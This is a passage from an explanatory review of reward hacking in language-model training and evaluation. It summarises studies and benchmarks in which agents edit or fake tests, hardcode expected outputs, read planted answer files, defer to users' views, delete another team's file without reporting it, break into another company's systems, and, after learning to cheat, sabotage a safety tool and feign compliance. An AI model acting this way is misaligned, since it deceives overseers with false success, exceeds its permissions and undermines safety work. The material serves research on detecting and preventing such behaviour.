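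Rare behaviours can matter in large training runs. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a run with over 100 million rollouts, where a behaviour that occurred once in a million attempts would have occurred about 100 times. The outcome also depends partly on luck in sampling. In Geodesic's simulations, some starting points led to the proper solution when each step used exact averages. With small samples, some runs from the same starting points happened to cheat early and then learned to cheat. Geodesic cautions that such simulations, with only three possible actions, don't prove that language models behave this way.

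### The arrival of the frequent

In evolution, a variant that mutations often produce can win simply by appearing first. Schaper and Louis (2014), in *The Arrival of the Frequent*, simulated populations of RNA molecules. Mutations change an RNA molecule's sequence, but selection acts on the shape the sequence folds into. Many sequences fold into the same shape, and a small minority of shapes account for most sequences. Schaper and Louis found that the time until a shape first appears is roughly inversely proportional to the chance that a mutation produces it. In one system, they estimated that the rarest reachable shapes would take about ten billion times as long to appear as the most common ones.

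They then started populations on one shape and made two other shapes fitter. Mutations produced one of these two more often than the other, and no single mutation could turn either into the other. The more frequent shape was much more likely to take over the population, even when the rarer one was much fitter. Suppose mutations produce shape A once in 100 generations on average and shape B once in 10,000. Shape A will then appear first 99% of the time, no matter how fit B is. The replicator example omits this effect because it gives every behaviour a share from the start. In a finite population, the better solution may still have a share of zero when the worse one takes over.

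Frequent shapes also tend to be simple. In *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* (2022), Johnston, Dingle and colleagues simulated shapes that assemble themselves from square tiles according to a binary genome. They gave all 13,079,255 possible 16-tile shapes the same fitness, yet the 17 most symmetric shapes made up about 30% of the outcomes.

Selection cannot have caused this preference, because every 16-tile shape was equally fit. A symmetric shape repeats the same parts, so it takes less information to specify, and more genomes produce it. When Johnston and colleagues drew 100 million genomes at random, without selection, the frequencies of the 16-tile shapes closely matched those in the evolved populations. Mingard and colleagues found a similar bias towards simple rules when they sampled networks with random parameters.

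Johnston and colleagues found the same bias toward symmetry in real protein complexes, but this is weaker evidence because symmetry may also be useful to a cell. For RNA, *Phenotype Bias Determines How Natural RNA Structures Occupy the Morphospace* reports that sampling random sequences predicts well how often different structures occur in nature, even though the sampling doesn't account for selection.

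In evolution, then, solutions with short descriptions are often also common. This isn't necessarily true for a language model, because its attempts are far from random. Pretraining on large amounts of text has already made some long, complicated behaviours common and some simple ones rare.

### When does hacking take over?

The replicator equation suggests that the more often a language model hacks before training, the sooner hacking will take over. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) tested this with 325 training runs on programming problems, using two sizes of the language model Qwen3. The scoring had a known loophole, which took one of two forms. In one, the prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests() would check the solution but did not show the function, so a model could write its own lenient run_tests() and earn the same reward as for a correct program. In the other,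 passing the examples printed in the prompt was enough for full reward, so a model could write the expected outputs directly into its code.

A successful hack earned no more reward than a correct program, but it also worked on problems that the model could not solve, so a policy that always hacked could score higher on average than one that always tried to solve each problem.

Deng and colleagues recorded the first training step at which at least half of the attempts were hacks. A model that hacked more before training could take substantially longer to reach this step than one that hacked less. The initial hacking rate is probably still one factor among several, because it helped predict the timing in earlier work they cite. Chance also matters. When they used five runs to predict when five others with identical settings would typically reach this step, the prediction was off by 24% on average.

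Other training settings changed when the takeover happened, even with the same starting model. More attempts per problem could make it happen earlier, probably because a rare hack was then more likely to occur and earn a reward. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, also affected the timing.

Hacking also took over earlier when the easiest problems came first than it did under many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems for later, when few correct solutions compete with the hacks. This fits the replicator equation, in which a hack's advantage is its reward minus the average reward. The average is low on problems where most other attempts fail, so the hack's advantage is larger.

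One result from the version with printed examples goes against the simple forecast. Among the attempts that passed only the examples, programs with the answers written in were at first much rarer than incorrect programs, but they came to dominate, perhaps because they earned the reward more reliably.

Deng and colleagues also built a simulator that tracks the shares of correct, hacking and other attempts separately for each problem. When the model earns a reward on one problem, the simulator can change the shares on all the others, which a replicator equation with a single set of shares can't do. After fitting the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model, they predicted the typical takeover step in the larger model with an average error of 11%. They also used it to choose four new orders for the problems. In real training runs, these orders delayed the takeover by 97% on average compared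 with four standard ones.

### Finding a loophole and exploiting it

How soon a model finds a loophole during training and how fast the exploit then spreads can depend on different things. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied the two separately in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small language model on open-ended tasks, and a larger model scored each answer against a rubric, or list of criteria. A second scoring model added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer contained a particular feature, such as self-praise. They tried four features on two datasets, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for health questions, and hacking began in six of the eight combinations.

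| Feature that earned the bonus | Dataset | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began | Success when asked for the feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 0.53 | 478 | 95% |
| Three-part format | VerInstruct | 0.86 | 301 | 66% |
| Particular words | VerInstruct | 1.09 | 116 | 100% |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 0.57 | 460 | 95% |
| Particular words | HealthBench | 0.91 | 91 | 100% |
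| Blessing phrases | HealthBench | 1.02 | 68 | 99% |

The odds ratio compares how often the feature occurred in good and poor answers during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. If 20% of good answers and 30% of poor ones had the feature, the odds would be 0.25 and 0.43, a ratio of 0.58. On each dataset, hacking began sooner when the ratio was higher. According to the researchers, this happened because training was already strengthening good answers, so a feature that often accompanied them became more common too.

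Six runs are too few to rule out other causes, such as differences in how common the features were at the start. The researchers suspect that hacking never began in the other two combinations (blessing phrases on VerInstruct and the format on HealthBench) because those features were rare at the start.

In every run except the one with the three-part format, use of the feature rose by at least 40% within 100 steps after hacking began. The three-part format was also the hardest feature for the model to produce when asked. Self-praise was easy to produce and spread quickly, but hacking with it began last. A loophole can therefore be easy to exploit but hard to find. The evidence that hard-to-produce features spread slowly is limited because it comes from only one feature.

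The researchers also varied the size of the bonus, but the format took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of high-scoring answers whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1. The replicator equation predicts faster growth with a larger bonus. One possible reason is that GRPO, the training method they used, typically divides rewards by their spread within a group, which can cancel part of an increase in the bonus.

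### Behaviour that spreads by association

A feature can spread because it accompanies rewarded answers, even if it earns no reward itself. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that reinforcement learning follows the Price equation, which George Price introduced in 1970 to describe natural selection. For any trait that one can recognise from the text of an answer, the equation is

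change in the average trait = covariance of ω and s

where s is how strongly an answer shows the trait, and ω is the factor by which a training step multiplies the answer's probability. The covariance is positive if answers with the trait tend to become more probable.

Suppose half of a model's answers are correct. A polite opening appears in 60% of the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones, which makes 40% of all answers. A training step then raises the share of correct answers from 50% to 60%, without favouring polite answers over other correct ones. Polite openings now appear in 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 20% = 44% of answers. This is an increase of 4 percentage points, which equals the covariance. If no answer had a polite opening, the covariance would be zero and the trait could not spread.

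Breeders know well that selecting for one trait can change others. From 1959, the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred silver foxes only for tameness, and within a few generations they also had floppy ears and spotted coats.

Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small language model that answered arithmetic questions with four options. Each prompt contained a suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestions had been right at least half the time during training, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in later tests. When they had been right 10% or 25% of the time, which is no better than guessing among four options, it ignored them.

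The model learned to follow suggestions that were right half the time, a shortcut that could earn at most half the available reward and scored lower than correct arithmetic. But following a correct suggestion did earn a reward, so this trait sometimes caused success rather than just accompanying it. The researchers' simulation is a clearer case of a trait spreading by association. They gave some possible answers a trait that had no effect on the reward, and it became more common if it happened to correlate with quality.

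The Price equation follows from the definitions of its terms, so its close match with the measured changes is mainly evidence that the researchers estimated those terms accurately. Soubki and colleagues describe the equation as a way to account for changes between two stages of training, not to forecast later ones.

### Habits from pretraining

Reinforcement learning starts from what a model already does, so its outcome depends on earlier training. This dependence is hard to study in most language models because their developers don't disclose all the training data. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) therefore trained their own models from scratch for *Echo Chamber*. The training text included three collections of solved math problems, each with a recognisable format. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 had solutions in two different styles of computer code, and OpenMathInstruct2 had solutions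 in ordinary language. The researchers then used reinforcement learning on grade-school math problems, rewarding only correct answers.

The models quickly settled on one format and mostly stopped using the others. In one run with all three formats, a model with 150 million parameters was writing almost everything in the TinyGSM format before finishing its first pass through the problems. Its accuracy also rose most during this period. In most runs, the models settled on the format that had been most accurate before reinforcement learning began.

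The format that was most common at the start did not always become dominant. One model started with 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format, but soon switched mainly to TinyGSM. A lead of about two to one is small, because under the replicator equation, a format whose answers were correct 10 percentage points more often would erase it in about 8 units of time.

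A model can also settle on the less accurate format. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in the training text, the new model started with similar shares of the two formats, then changed almost entirely to OpenMathInstruct1. Its TinyGSM answers had been more accurate at the start, and its overall accuracy fell. Starting shares and starting rewards therefore do not fully determine the outcome. The model may also have been able to improve faster at one format than the other, which the simple replicator example leaves out.

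The format also depended on the model's size. Models with 150 million parameters usually settled on TinyGSM's simple code, while those with a billion tended to write solutions in ordinary language. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the larger models were better at reaching correct answers without code.

In a simpler demonstration, Barzdukas and colleagues trained a small language model to answer as "Alice" about half the time and as "Bob" the rest. Alice answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, while Bob did the opposite. After reinforcement learning on questions labelled A, the model always answered as Alice. Its accuracy on the same questions labelled B fell from 40% to zero because Alice refused them, even though the model could still answer them when they were labelled A.

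This kind of selection can also make a model's attempts less varied. In Zhao and colleagues' run with all three formats, the model became more likely to solve a problem on a single attempt, but slightly less likely to solve it at least once in 64 attempts. If a model loses some of its less common ways of solving problems, later training has fewer alternatives to strengthen.

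## What do current language models do when a shortcut is open?

Many language models now work as agents, carrying out a task in many steps, such as opening files, running code and checking results. An agent that has to make a program pass its tests can fix the program, but it can often edit the tests instead. To measure how often models take such shortcuts, researchers give them tasks with a known loophole. Researchers don't train the models during these evaluations, so the results reflect behavior learned in earlier training.

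If a task is impossible, a model can score only by cheating, so its cheating rate measures only how readily it cheats when it would otherwise fail. A test can show that a model favors the easy solution only if the task can also be solved honestly.

### Tasks that no honest program can pass

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests for programming tasks from two established collections so that no correct program could pass. In one task, a correct function returns 2 for a certain input, but the altered test expects 3. They instructed the models to follow the written description and leave the tests alone, so a model could pass only by cheating.

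When one expected value in the tests was wrong, GPT-5 still passed 76% of the tasks adapted from SWE-bench, which come from real software projects with many files. It passed 54% of them when two tests contradicted each other. On short, self-contained problems from LiveCodeBench with one wrong value, it passed only 2.9%. Some models edited the tests, while others wrote code that recognised the test input or returned an object that counted as equal to anything.

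The wording of the prompt made a large difference. On LiveCodeBench problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated up to 92% of the time under the looser prompts, although these also prohibited changing the tests. Its cheating rate fell to 1% under a stricter prompt that included an instruction to stop and explain if a test was wrong. The rate for OpenAI's o3 fell from over 85% to 33%.

The SWE-bench figures come from runs that already used a strict prompt. Zhong and colleagues then let the models end a task and ask for a human by submitting a set phrase. On the tasks with contradictory tests, this reduced cheating from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Much of the OpenAI models' cheating therefore depended on their having no accepted way to give up.

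### Tasks with an honest solution

In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents tables of numbers and asked them to write programs that predict one column from the others. The agents could see their score on a public test set. The researchers also scored the programs on a hidden set in which the shortcut no longer worked.

In one task, many rows came from the same source, such as a device. Suppose the target is a device's daily electricity use. The other columns suggest 30 units, but this device always uses 8 more. A model that uses only those columns predicts 30, while a program that averages the device's other readings correctly predicts 38. Averaging doesn't work for a new device, because it has no other readings.

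| Task | Honest solution | Shortcut | Judged as reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sources | Learn the general pattern | Look up other rows from the same source | 82.5% |
| Near-duplicate rows | Learn the general pattern | Copy the answer from a near-identical row | 72.5% |
| Random labels | Report that there is no pattern | Fit the public test labels | 16.3% |

Two language models judged each run, and on average they classified 57.1% as reward hacking. The rates ranged from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. Kimi's rate was low partly because it often recorded no experiments. Among the runs where it recorded experiments, the rate was 46.8%.

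The agents hacked least on random labels, the one task where honest work could not improve the score, so an impossible task is not enough to make agents cheat. The shortcut in that task was to use the test labels, which the instructions explicitly prohibited. The judges also did not count an agent as hacking if it read the labels but submitted a program that did not use them.

The shortcut was optional in the other two tasks, but it scored higher than any honest program could. BaitBench therefore shows that agents will take a shortcut that improves their score, but not whether they would take one that only saves effort. Calling the shortcut "cheating" is also debatable for half of the runs, in which the prompt's only stated goal was the lowest error. Looking up a device's past readings is a sensible method if the program will be used on the same devices.

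The other half are stronger evidence because the prompt warned against relying on repeated sources, duplicates and similar leaks, yet the judges still classified 54.0% of those runs as hacking. In the runs that both judges classified as hacking, six of the seven agents showed awareness of the shortcut at least 88% of the time, so ignorance does not explain the result.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) comes closer to testing whether models prefer less work. Agents used software tools to complete multi-step tasks, and some of the available shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step, mainly saved effort. Across 13 models, the rate of shortcut-taking ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. These rates are much lower than BaitBench's. That would be consistent with models taking shortcuts mostly to get a better score, but the benchmarks differ in too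 many other ways to establish this.

### Tasks that only look possible

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agents on ten kinds of work, including mathematics, writing and protein design. The prompts made clear that the agent should do its own work, usually without listing what was forbidden. Most tasks contained a clue that led to a file with the answer. In one, an agent had to work out where a photograph was taken by examining the scene, and the image's metadata pointed to a file of coordinates. Agents were counted as cheating if they tried to read the file, but not if they only noticed the clue.

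The average rates ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. But in several tasks, the program checking the answers rejected honest work. When agents had to count the pieces of a jigsaw puzzle, the checker accepted a planted number and rejected the true count. In the writing task, it passed only text that matched another candidate's almost exactly. CheatBench therefore mixes tasks that agents could pass honestly with tasks that only appeared to allow it.

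The software tasks could be solved honestly, because each came from a project whose developers had already fixed the fault. The shortcut was to search the project's history for that fix. GPT-6 Sol never did this, although it cheated in every writing task. DeepSeek V4 Pro looked for the existing fix in 68% of the software tasks, even though an honest solution was possible.

### Difficulty and instructions

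Several results suggest that agents cheat more when honest work is hard, although none of these studies varied difficulty alone. In BaitBench, the hacking rate fell from 70.7% with 100 rows of data to 47.9% with 100,000. More data makes the general pattern easier to learn, so an honest program can do better. But the rate did not fall in the task with repeated sources, where the agents kept using the lookup. Zhong and colleagues found that letting models try again after a failed submission raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%.

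Failure can come before cheating, as in one of CheatBench's examples. Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein, and the checker rejected seven designs in a row. The model then searched for a colleague's submission. It wrote that it shouldn't look at the submission because copying would misrepresent its own abilities, but opened it with the next command.

Phan and colleagues also repeated a chess experiment in which agents could secretly consult a chess engine. They first told the agents that the test measured whether an agent could beat the best chess algorithms, which no language model could do on its own. GPT-6 Astra used the engine in 90% of 20 games, and Claude Fable 5.1 in 30%. When the researchers changed the sentence to refer to "other players", the rates fell to 15% and zero. The opponent was the same in both versions, so the drop came from the change in the test's stated goal.

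Explicit instructions reduce cheating much more in some models than in others. Phan and colleagues added one of two short reminders to their prompts.

| Agent | No reminder | Told not to cheat | Told to do its own work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 59% | 80% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47% | 3% | 4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46% | 13% | 16% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 37% | 17% | 22% |

BaitBench's warning lowered the average rate by only 6.2 percentage points. GPT-5.4's rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%, but DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose from 51.1% to 59.4%. Asking agents to assess the validity of each experiment as they recorded it made no difference.

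One possible reason the strict prompt in ImpossibleBench worked so much better is that it included instructions for what to do instead of cheating. The agents in BaitBench had instructions to keep improving their score until time ran out, and the warning did not change that goal.

### From METR's findings to Gray Swan's

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, published early findings in June 2025. According to EA Crux Project's *Reward Hacking*, METR found reward hacking in 1% to 2% of all attempts by o3. The model rewrote timers and modified the code that scored it. On one task, it eventually hacked in every attempt, so a model can have a low average rate of reward hacking and still always cheat on a particular task.

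The most recent large comparison comes from the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which the AI security company Gray Swan (2026) launched on 1 December. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes its reward-hacking test as 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. The test counts three behaviors as reward hacking: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was using and did not report the deletion.

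Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra hacked in 0.8% of Gray Swan's public tests, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* adds that models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot had double-digit rates. Gray Swan pays for these tests itself, but it also does private work for AI developers.

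GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% in Gray Swan's scenarios is a much better result than o3's 1% to 2% on METR's tasks, even though the figures are close. Gray Swan built its scenarios to contain an easy loophole, while METR's figure covers all attempts at ordinary test tasks, many of which may not have had one.

Some models took part in both CheatBench and Gray Swan's test.

| Model | CheatBench | Gray Swan |
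|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 4.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47% | between 0.7% and 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 62.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 78% | 50.9% |

Both tests separate the first two models from the last two, which is good evidence that the two pairs really differ. But GPT-6 Astra cheated at least five times as often in CheatBench as in Gray Swan's test, so a low rate on one set of loopholes is a poor predictor of how the same model will behave on another.

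### Do more capable models take fewer shortcuts?

Greater capability can push the rate in either direction. A more capable model succeeds honestly more often, so it has less need to cheat, but it is also better at finding loopholes. A simple way to separate finding from using is

cheating rate = share of attempts in which the model finds the shortcut × share of those in which it uses it

If a model finds the shortcut in 30% of attempts and uses it half of those times, it cheats in 15% of attempts. If a newer model finds the shortcut in 90% of attempts and uses it only a fifth of those times, it cheats in 18%. The newer model cheats slightly more often even though it is much less likely to use a shortcut it has found.

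Phan and colleagues compared older and newer models on four matched tasks. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer of the planted clues than GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and they also cheated less often after finding one. Better searching therefore doesn't fully explain the newer models' higher cheating rates. Even so, GPT-5 cheated in 95% of the photograph tasks, compared with 5% of the protein tasks.

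In ImpossibleBench, more capable models generally cheated more, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. OpenAI reports a similar improvement between two of its models. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol, though these flags also cover behaviour other than shortcuts.

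Capability alone does not determine how often a model cheats. In Gray Swan's benchmark, the models with the lowest and highest cheating rates, 0.8% and 62.8%, are both from 2026, and the seven with the lowest rates are all from OpenAI and Anthropic. Differences in how developers train their models more plausibly explain such a large gap, although the benchmark can't show which part of the training is responsible. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* treats the effect of further capability gains as an open question.

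### Deciding before reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning should lead to the answer. A model can take a shortcut here without tampering or using forbidden files, by settling on an answer at the start and then writing reasoning that appears to support it.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, looked for shortcuts in two small Qwen models, with three and four billion parameters. In one setup, the prompt said that a Stanford professor believed the answer was a certain value, which was always correct. In another, the question's number was the correct answer, as in the experiments by Wang, Joshi and colleagues. In a third, the scoring program also accepted some wrong answers, such as any multiple of 5 in the math problems. A response counted as a shortcut if it passed with the hint or the faulty scoring but failed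 without it.

The researchers then measured how strongly the model's probabilities favoured one answer after each step of the written reasoning. Confidence grew gradually in honest responses but tended to be high from the beginning in shortcut responses.

On math problems, this difference separated shortcut from honest responses with an AUC of 0.78 when the prompt cited the professor and 0.87 when it disguised the answer as a question number. Guessing would give 0.5. On code problems with the professor's answer, the AUC was only 0.64. A larger model that only read the reasoning generally did worse, because the reasoning looked sound.

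A model can also be confident early because the question is easy, so early confidence doesn't prove that it took a shortcut. Zhang and colleagues used hard questions. In two of their three setups, they had trained the models to exploit the loophole. Their results show what this kind of shortcut looks like inside a model, but they don't measure how common it is in ordinary use.

Agreeing with the user is another shortcut that is hard to notice. CheatBench measures it by asking an agent for the probability of an event with and without mentioning the user's view. If the estimate rises from 40% to 46% when the user thinks the event is likely, the agent scores 10%, because the estimate moved 6 of the 60 points between 40% and 100%. Most agents scored between 9% and 20%, including some that cheated in most of the other tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the highest score, 35%.

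### What else comes with learning to cheat

In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Phan and colleagues note that reward gaming contributed to the break-in. An earlier experiment had linked cheating to more serious misconduct.

In a study published in November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, then trained it with reinforcement learning in real programming environments. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with imaginary criminals and pretend to follow safety rules. When the researchers asked it to help write code for their own safety study, it produced a deliberately weak tool for detecting misbehaviour. The Decoder describes the study in *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage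 and lie*.

This other misbehaviour increased at about the point in training when cheating took hold. It did not increase in a comparison run that used the same programming environments but penalised cheating, which is strong evidence that it came from learning to cheat and not from the programming practice. The researchers had told the model about the loopholes, so the experiment does not measure how often a model would find them by itself.

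After further training on human feedback, the model behaved well in conversation but continued to misbehave in programming tasks. Changing the prompt during the original training worked much better. Learning to use the shortcuts led to far less sabotage and deception when the prompt described them as permitted, and to more when the prompt strictly forbade them.

This is compatible with the finding that warnings reduce cheating, because the warnings came at different times. In CheatBench, the model has already finished training when it sees the reminder. If the reminder is present during training and cheating still earns the reward, each successful hack also rewards the model for disobeying. The Decoder gives a similar explanation, in which permitting the model to use a loophole stops it from associating loopholes with bad behavior in general.

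*supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that training models on mild cheating can lead them to cheat in more serious cases. After training on examples where the hack did little harm, models successfully hacked 78% of tasks where it did serious harm, up from 28%. The tasks were all artificial and similar in structure, so the models may partly have learned how to handle that kind of task.

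### How much does a low rate prove?

A model might cheat less in a test because it recognises the test. Phan and colleagues checked whether agents' output expressed suspicion that their honesty was being tested. Agents that expressed this suspicion cheated in 74.6% of cases, compared with 62.3% for the rest, so suspicion did not generally prevent cheating. But an agent is more likely to suspect a trap after finding the planted file, and only agents that find the file have much chance to use it. That could raise the first figure even if suspicion makes an individual agent less likely to cheat. A model can also recognise a test without writing that it has, and OpenAI lists such awareness among the limitations of its own results.

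A second reason for doubt is that monitors miss some cheating. Zhong and colleagues tested language models as monitors on runs known to involve cheating. The monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on short programming problems, but only 42% to 65% on larger software projects. Suppose an old and a new model both cheat in 4% of attempts. If monitors catch 80% of the old model's cheating and 50% of the new model's, the recorded rate falls from 3.2% to 2% even though both models cheat equally often.

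Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found in *EvilGenie* that a language-model judge was highly effective at detecting cheating on programming tasks, but only in unambiguous cases. Asking a model whether it cheated is not reliable either. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it.

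Benchmarks with planted loopholes reduce this problem because the researchers know which file or function to watch, but these benchmarks can't count unplanned shortcuts. Phan and colleagues say that a low score on CheatBench shows only that an agent did not take the planted opportunities.

The recent low rates probably reflect a real improvement on familiar kinds of loopholes. Recognising tests would not easily explain why GPT-6.2 Astra does so much better than Gemini 3.8 Flash in the same scenarios, unless Astra recognises them far more often. But Gray Swan, quoted in TechRadar, says the target should be close to zero because agents meet such opportunities many times a day. If an agent has 100 independent opportunities and takes each with a probability of 0.8%, the chance that it cheats at least once is 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 55%. At 4.1%, the chance is over 98%.

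## Does closing a shortcut produce the intended solution?

When designers discover a shortcut, they usually try to stop it from working by adding training data on which it fails or changing the reward so that it no longer scores well. Either change removes one of the many high-scoring solutions. The optimiser then tends to find whichever remaining one is easiest to reach, which may be the intended solution or another shortcut.

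### Counterexamples and balanced data

In the cow example, the shape rule scored 98% on the 1,000 training photographs and the background rule scored 97.5%. Suppose the designers add 100 clear photographs of cows on sand. The shape rule gets all of them right and the background rule gets all of them wrong, so the scores become 98.2% and 88.6%. The gap grows from half a percentage point to almost ten, so learning shape instead of background now improves the training score much more.

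Designers can also balance the data by discarding photographs until every combination of animal and background is equally common. The background then no longer predicts the animal, but this can mean removing most of the data. The Waterbirds dataset has only 56 images of waterbirds on land, so a balanced version would keep 56 images from each of the four groups, or 224 out of 4,795.

Editing images avoids this loss. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, made a version of Waterbirds with two shortcuts, a background that matched the bird in 95% of the training images and a watermark that matched it in 90%. After ordinary training, a network pretrained on ImageNet was right 66.5% of the time on its worst group. Randomising only the backgrounds in the training images raised worst-group accuracy to 93.4%, randomising only the watermarks raised it to 85.8%, and randomising both raised it to 98.2%.

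Such edits must not change the bird. In one test, 5% of the edited images kept their original label but showed the wrong kind of bird. When the backgrounds were randomized and the watermark was left alone, these errors lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. In most of the faulty images, the watermark still matched the label but the bird did not, so the network learned to rely on the watermark over the bird.

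### Rules that hold across environments

To add counterexamples, designers have to know what the shortcut is. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in the paper with the cow and camel example, is meant to work without that knowledge. It requires data from several environments, such as different countries, and the shortcut must be more reliable in some than in others. The aim is to find features for which the same final classifier is best in every environment.

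Suppose that grass indicates a cow, and sand a camel, with a probability of 80% in one country's photographs and 90% in another's. A model that uses only the background and trains on all the photographs together will settle on 85%. This is too confident for the first country and not confident enough for the second. The two errors cancel out in the combined loss, so ordinary training has no reason to correct them. The practical version of IRM minimises

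sum over environments e of [ Rₑ(f) + λ × (slope of Rₑ(w × f) at w = 1)² ]

where f is the model's output, Rₑ is the loss in environment e, w is a number that multiplies the output, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the slope is zero, the model could not improve in that environment by becoming more or less confident. For the 85% rule under the logistic loss, the slope is 0.087 in one country and −0.087 in the other. Squaring the slopes stops them from cancelling. A rule that is equally reliable in both countries can have a slope of zero in both.

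Arjovsky and colleagues tested invariant risk minimisation (IRM) on coloured handwritten digits, which a network had to classify as below 5 or not. They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so the digit's shape predicted the label correctly only 75% of the time. Colour predicted it correctly 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test environment. During training, the colour shortcut was therefore more accurate than the intended solution of recognising the digit. Ordinary training reached 87.4% accuracy in the training environments and 17.1% in the test environment. IRM, which discourages reliance on features whose relationship to the label varies between training environments, reached 70.8% and 66.9%. Its test accuracy was close to the 73.0% achieved by a network without access to colour.

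The result depends on the choice of λ. If the only options were a colour rule and a digit rule, the colour rule would still be the better solution under the new objective unless λ was above about 19. Designers have to choose λ without seeing the environment where the model will be used. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) notes that IRM needs extensive tuning to get competitive results and often fails to find the invariant features it was designed to find.

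The number of environments also matters, because IRM does not penalize a shortcut that is equally reliable in all of them. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that IRM finds the invariant rule in linear models, but their theorem requires more environments as the number of features grows. In their experiments, two or three were enough.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, asked whether IRM and similar methods help on more realistic data. They trained 45,900 networks to compare nine methods, including ordinary training, on seven image collections that each came from several environments. They always tested on an environment left out of training. With a modern network, standard alterations to the training images and careful tuning, ordinary training matched the best of the other methods. On four of the collections, it beat the best published results by 0.8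 to 2 percentage points.

Some of the earlier advantage of special methods may have come from tuning. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that many papers did not explain how they chose their settings, so some researchers may have used the test data to choose them.

Later work has mostly found the same. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) describes the same pattern on other benchmarks and cites a theoretical result that, under common assumptions, no method can fundamentally outperform ordinary training. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) compared training objectives for recognising people's activities from their phones' motion sensors. None did significantly better than ordinary training, and several did significantly worse in one of the two test settings.

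These comparisons are weaker evidence about shortcuts whose correlation with the label reverses. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that in all their datasets except the coloured digits, a new environment changes what the images look like but probably not which label belongs to which image. IRM can help when the training environments expose the shortcut and λ is large enough, but designers seldom know in advance that both conditions hold.

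### When there are several shortcuts

Most of these experiments have one main shortcut. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) built UrbanCars, a dataset with two, for *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. Each car appears in front of an urban or rural background and next to an object such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In the training images, the background and the object each match the car 95% of the time.

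The researchers tried four methods that use labels for the shortcuts. The table covers two of them: group-robust training, which gives more weight to the groups with the most errors, and discarding images until the groups are balanced. The last three columns show how far accuracy differs from the average, in percentage points, when a cue points to the wrong kind of car.

| Training | Average accuracy | Only background misleads | Only object misleads | Both mislead |
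|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.8% | −14.6 | −11.3 | −68.5 |
| Group-robust, background labels only | 96.0% | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Balanced, background labels only | 92.6% | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Group-robust, both labels | 91.6% | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| Balanced, both labels | 71.1% | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |

When the researchers used only the background labels, the networks performed better with misleading backgrounds but much worse with misleading objects. Using only the object labels had the opposite effect. The other two methods produced the same pattern, though it was much weaker for the one that retrains only the last layer. Li and colleagues compare this to the arcade game Whac-A-Mole, in which hitting one mole makes another pop up.

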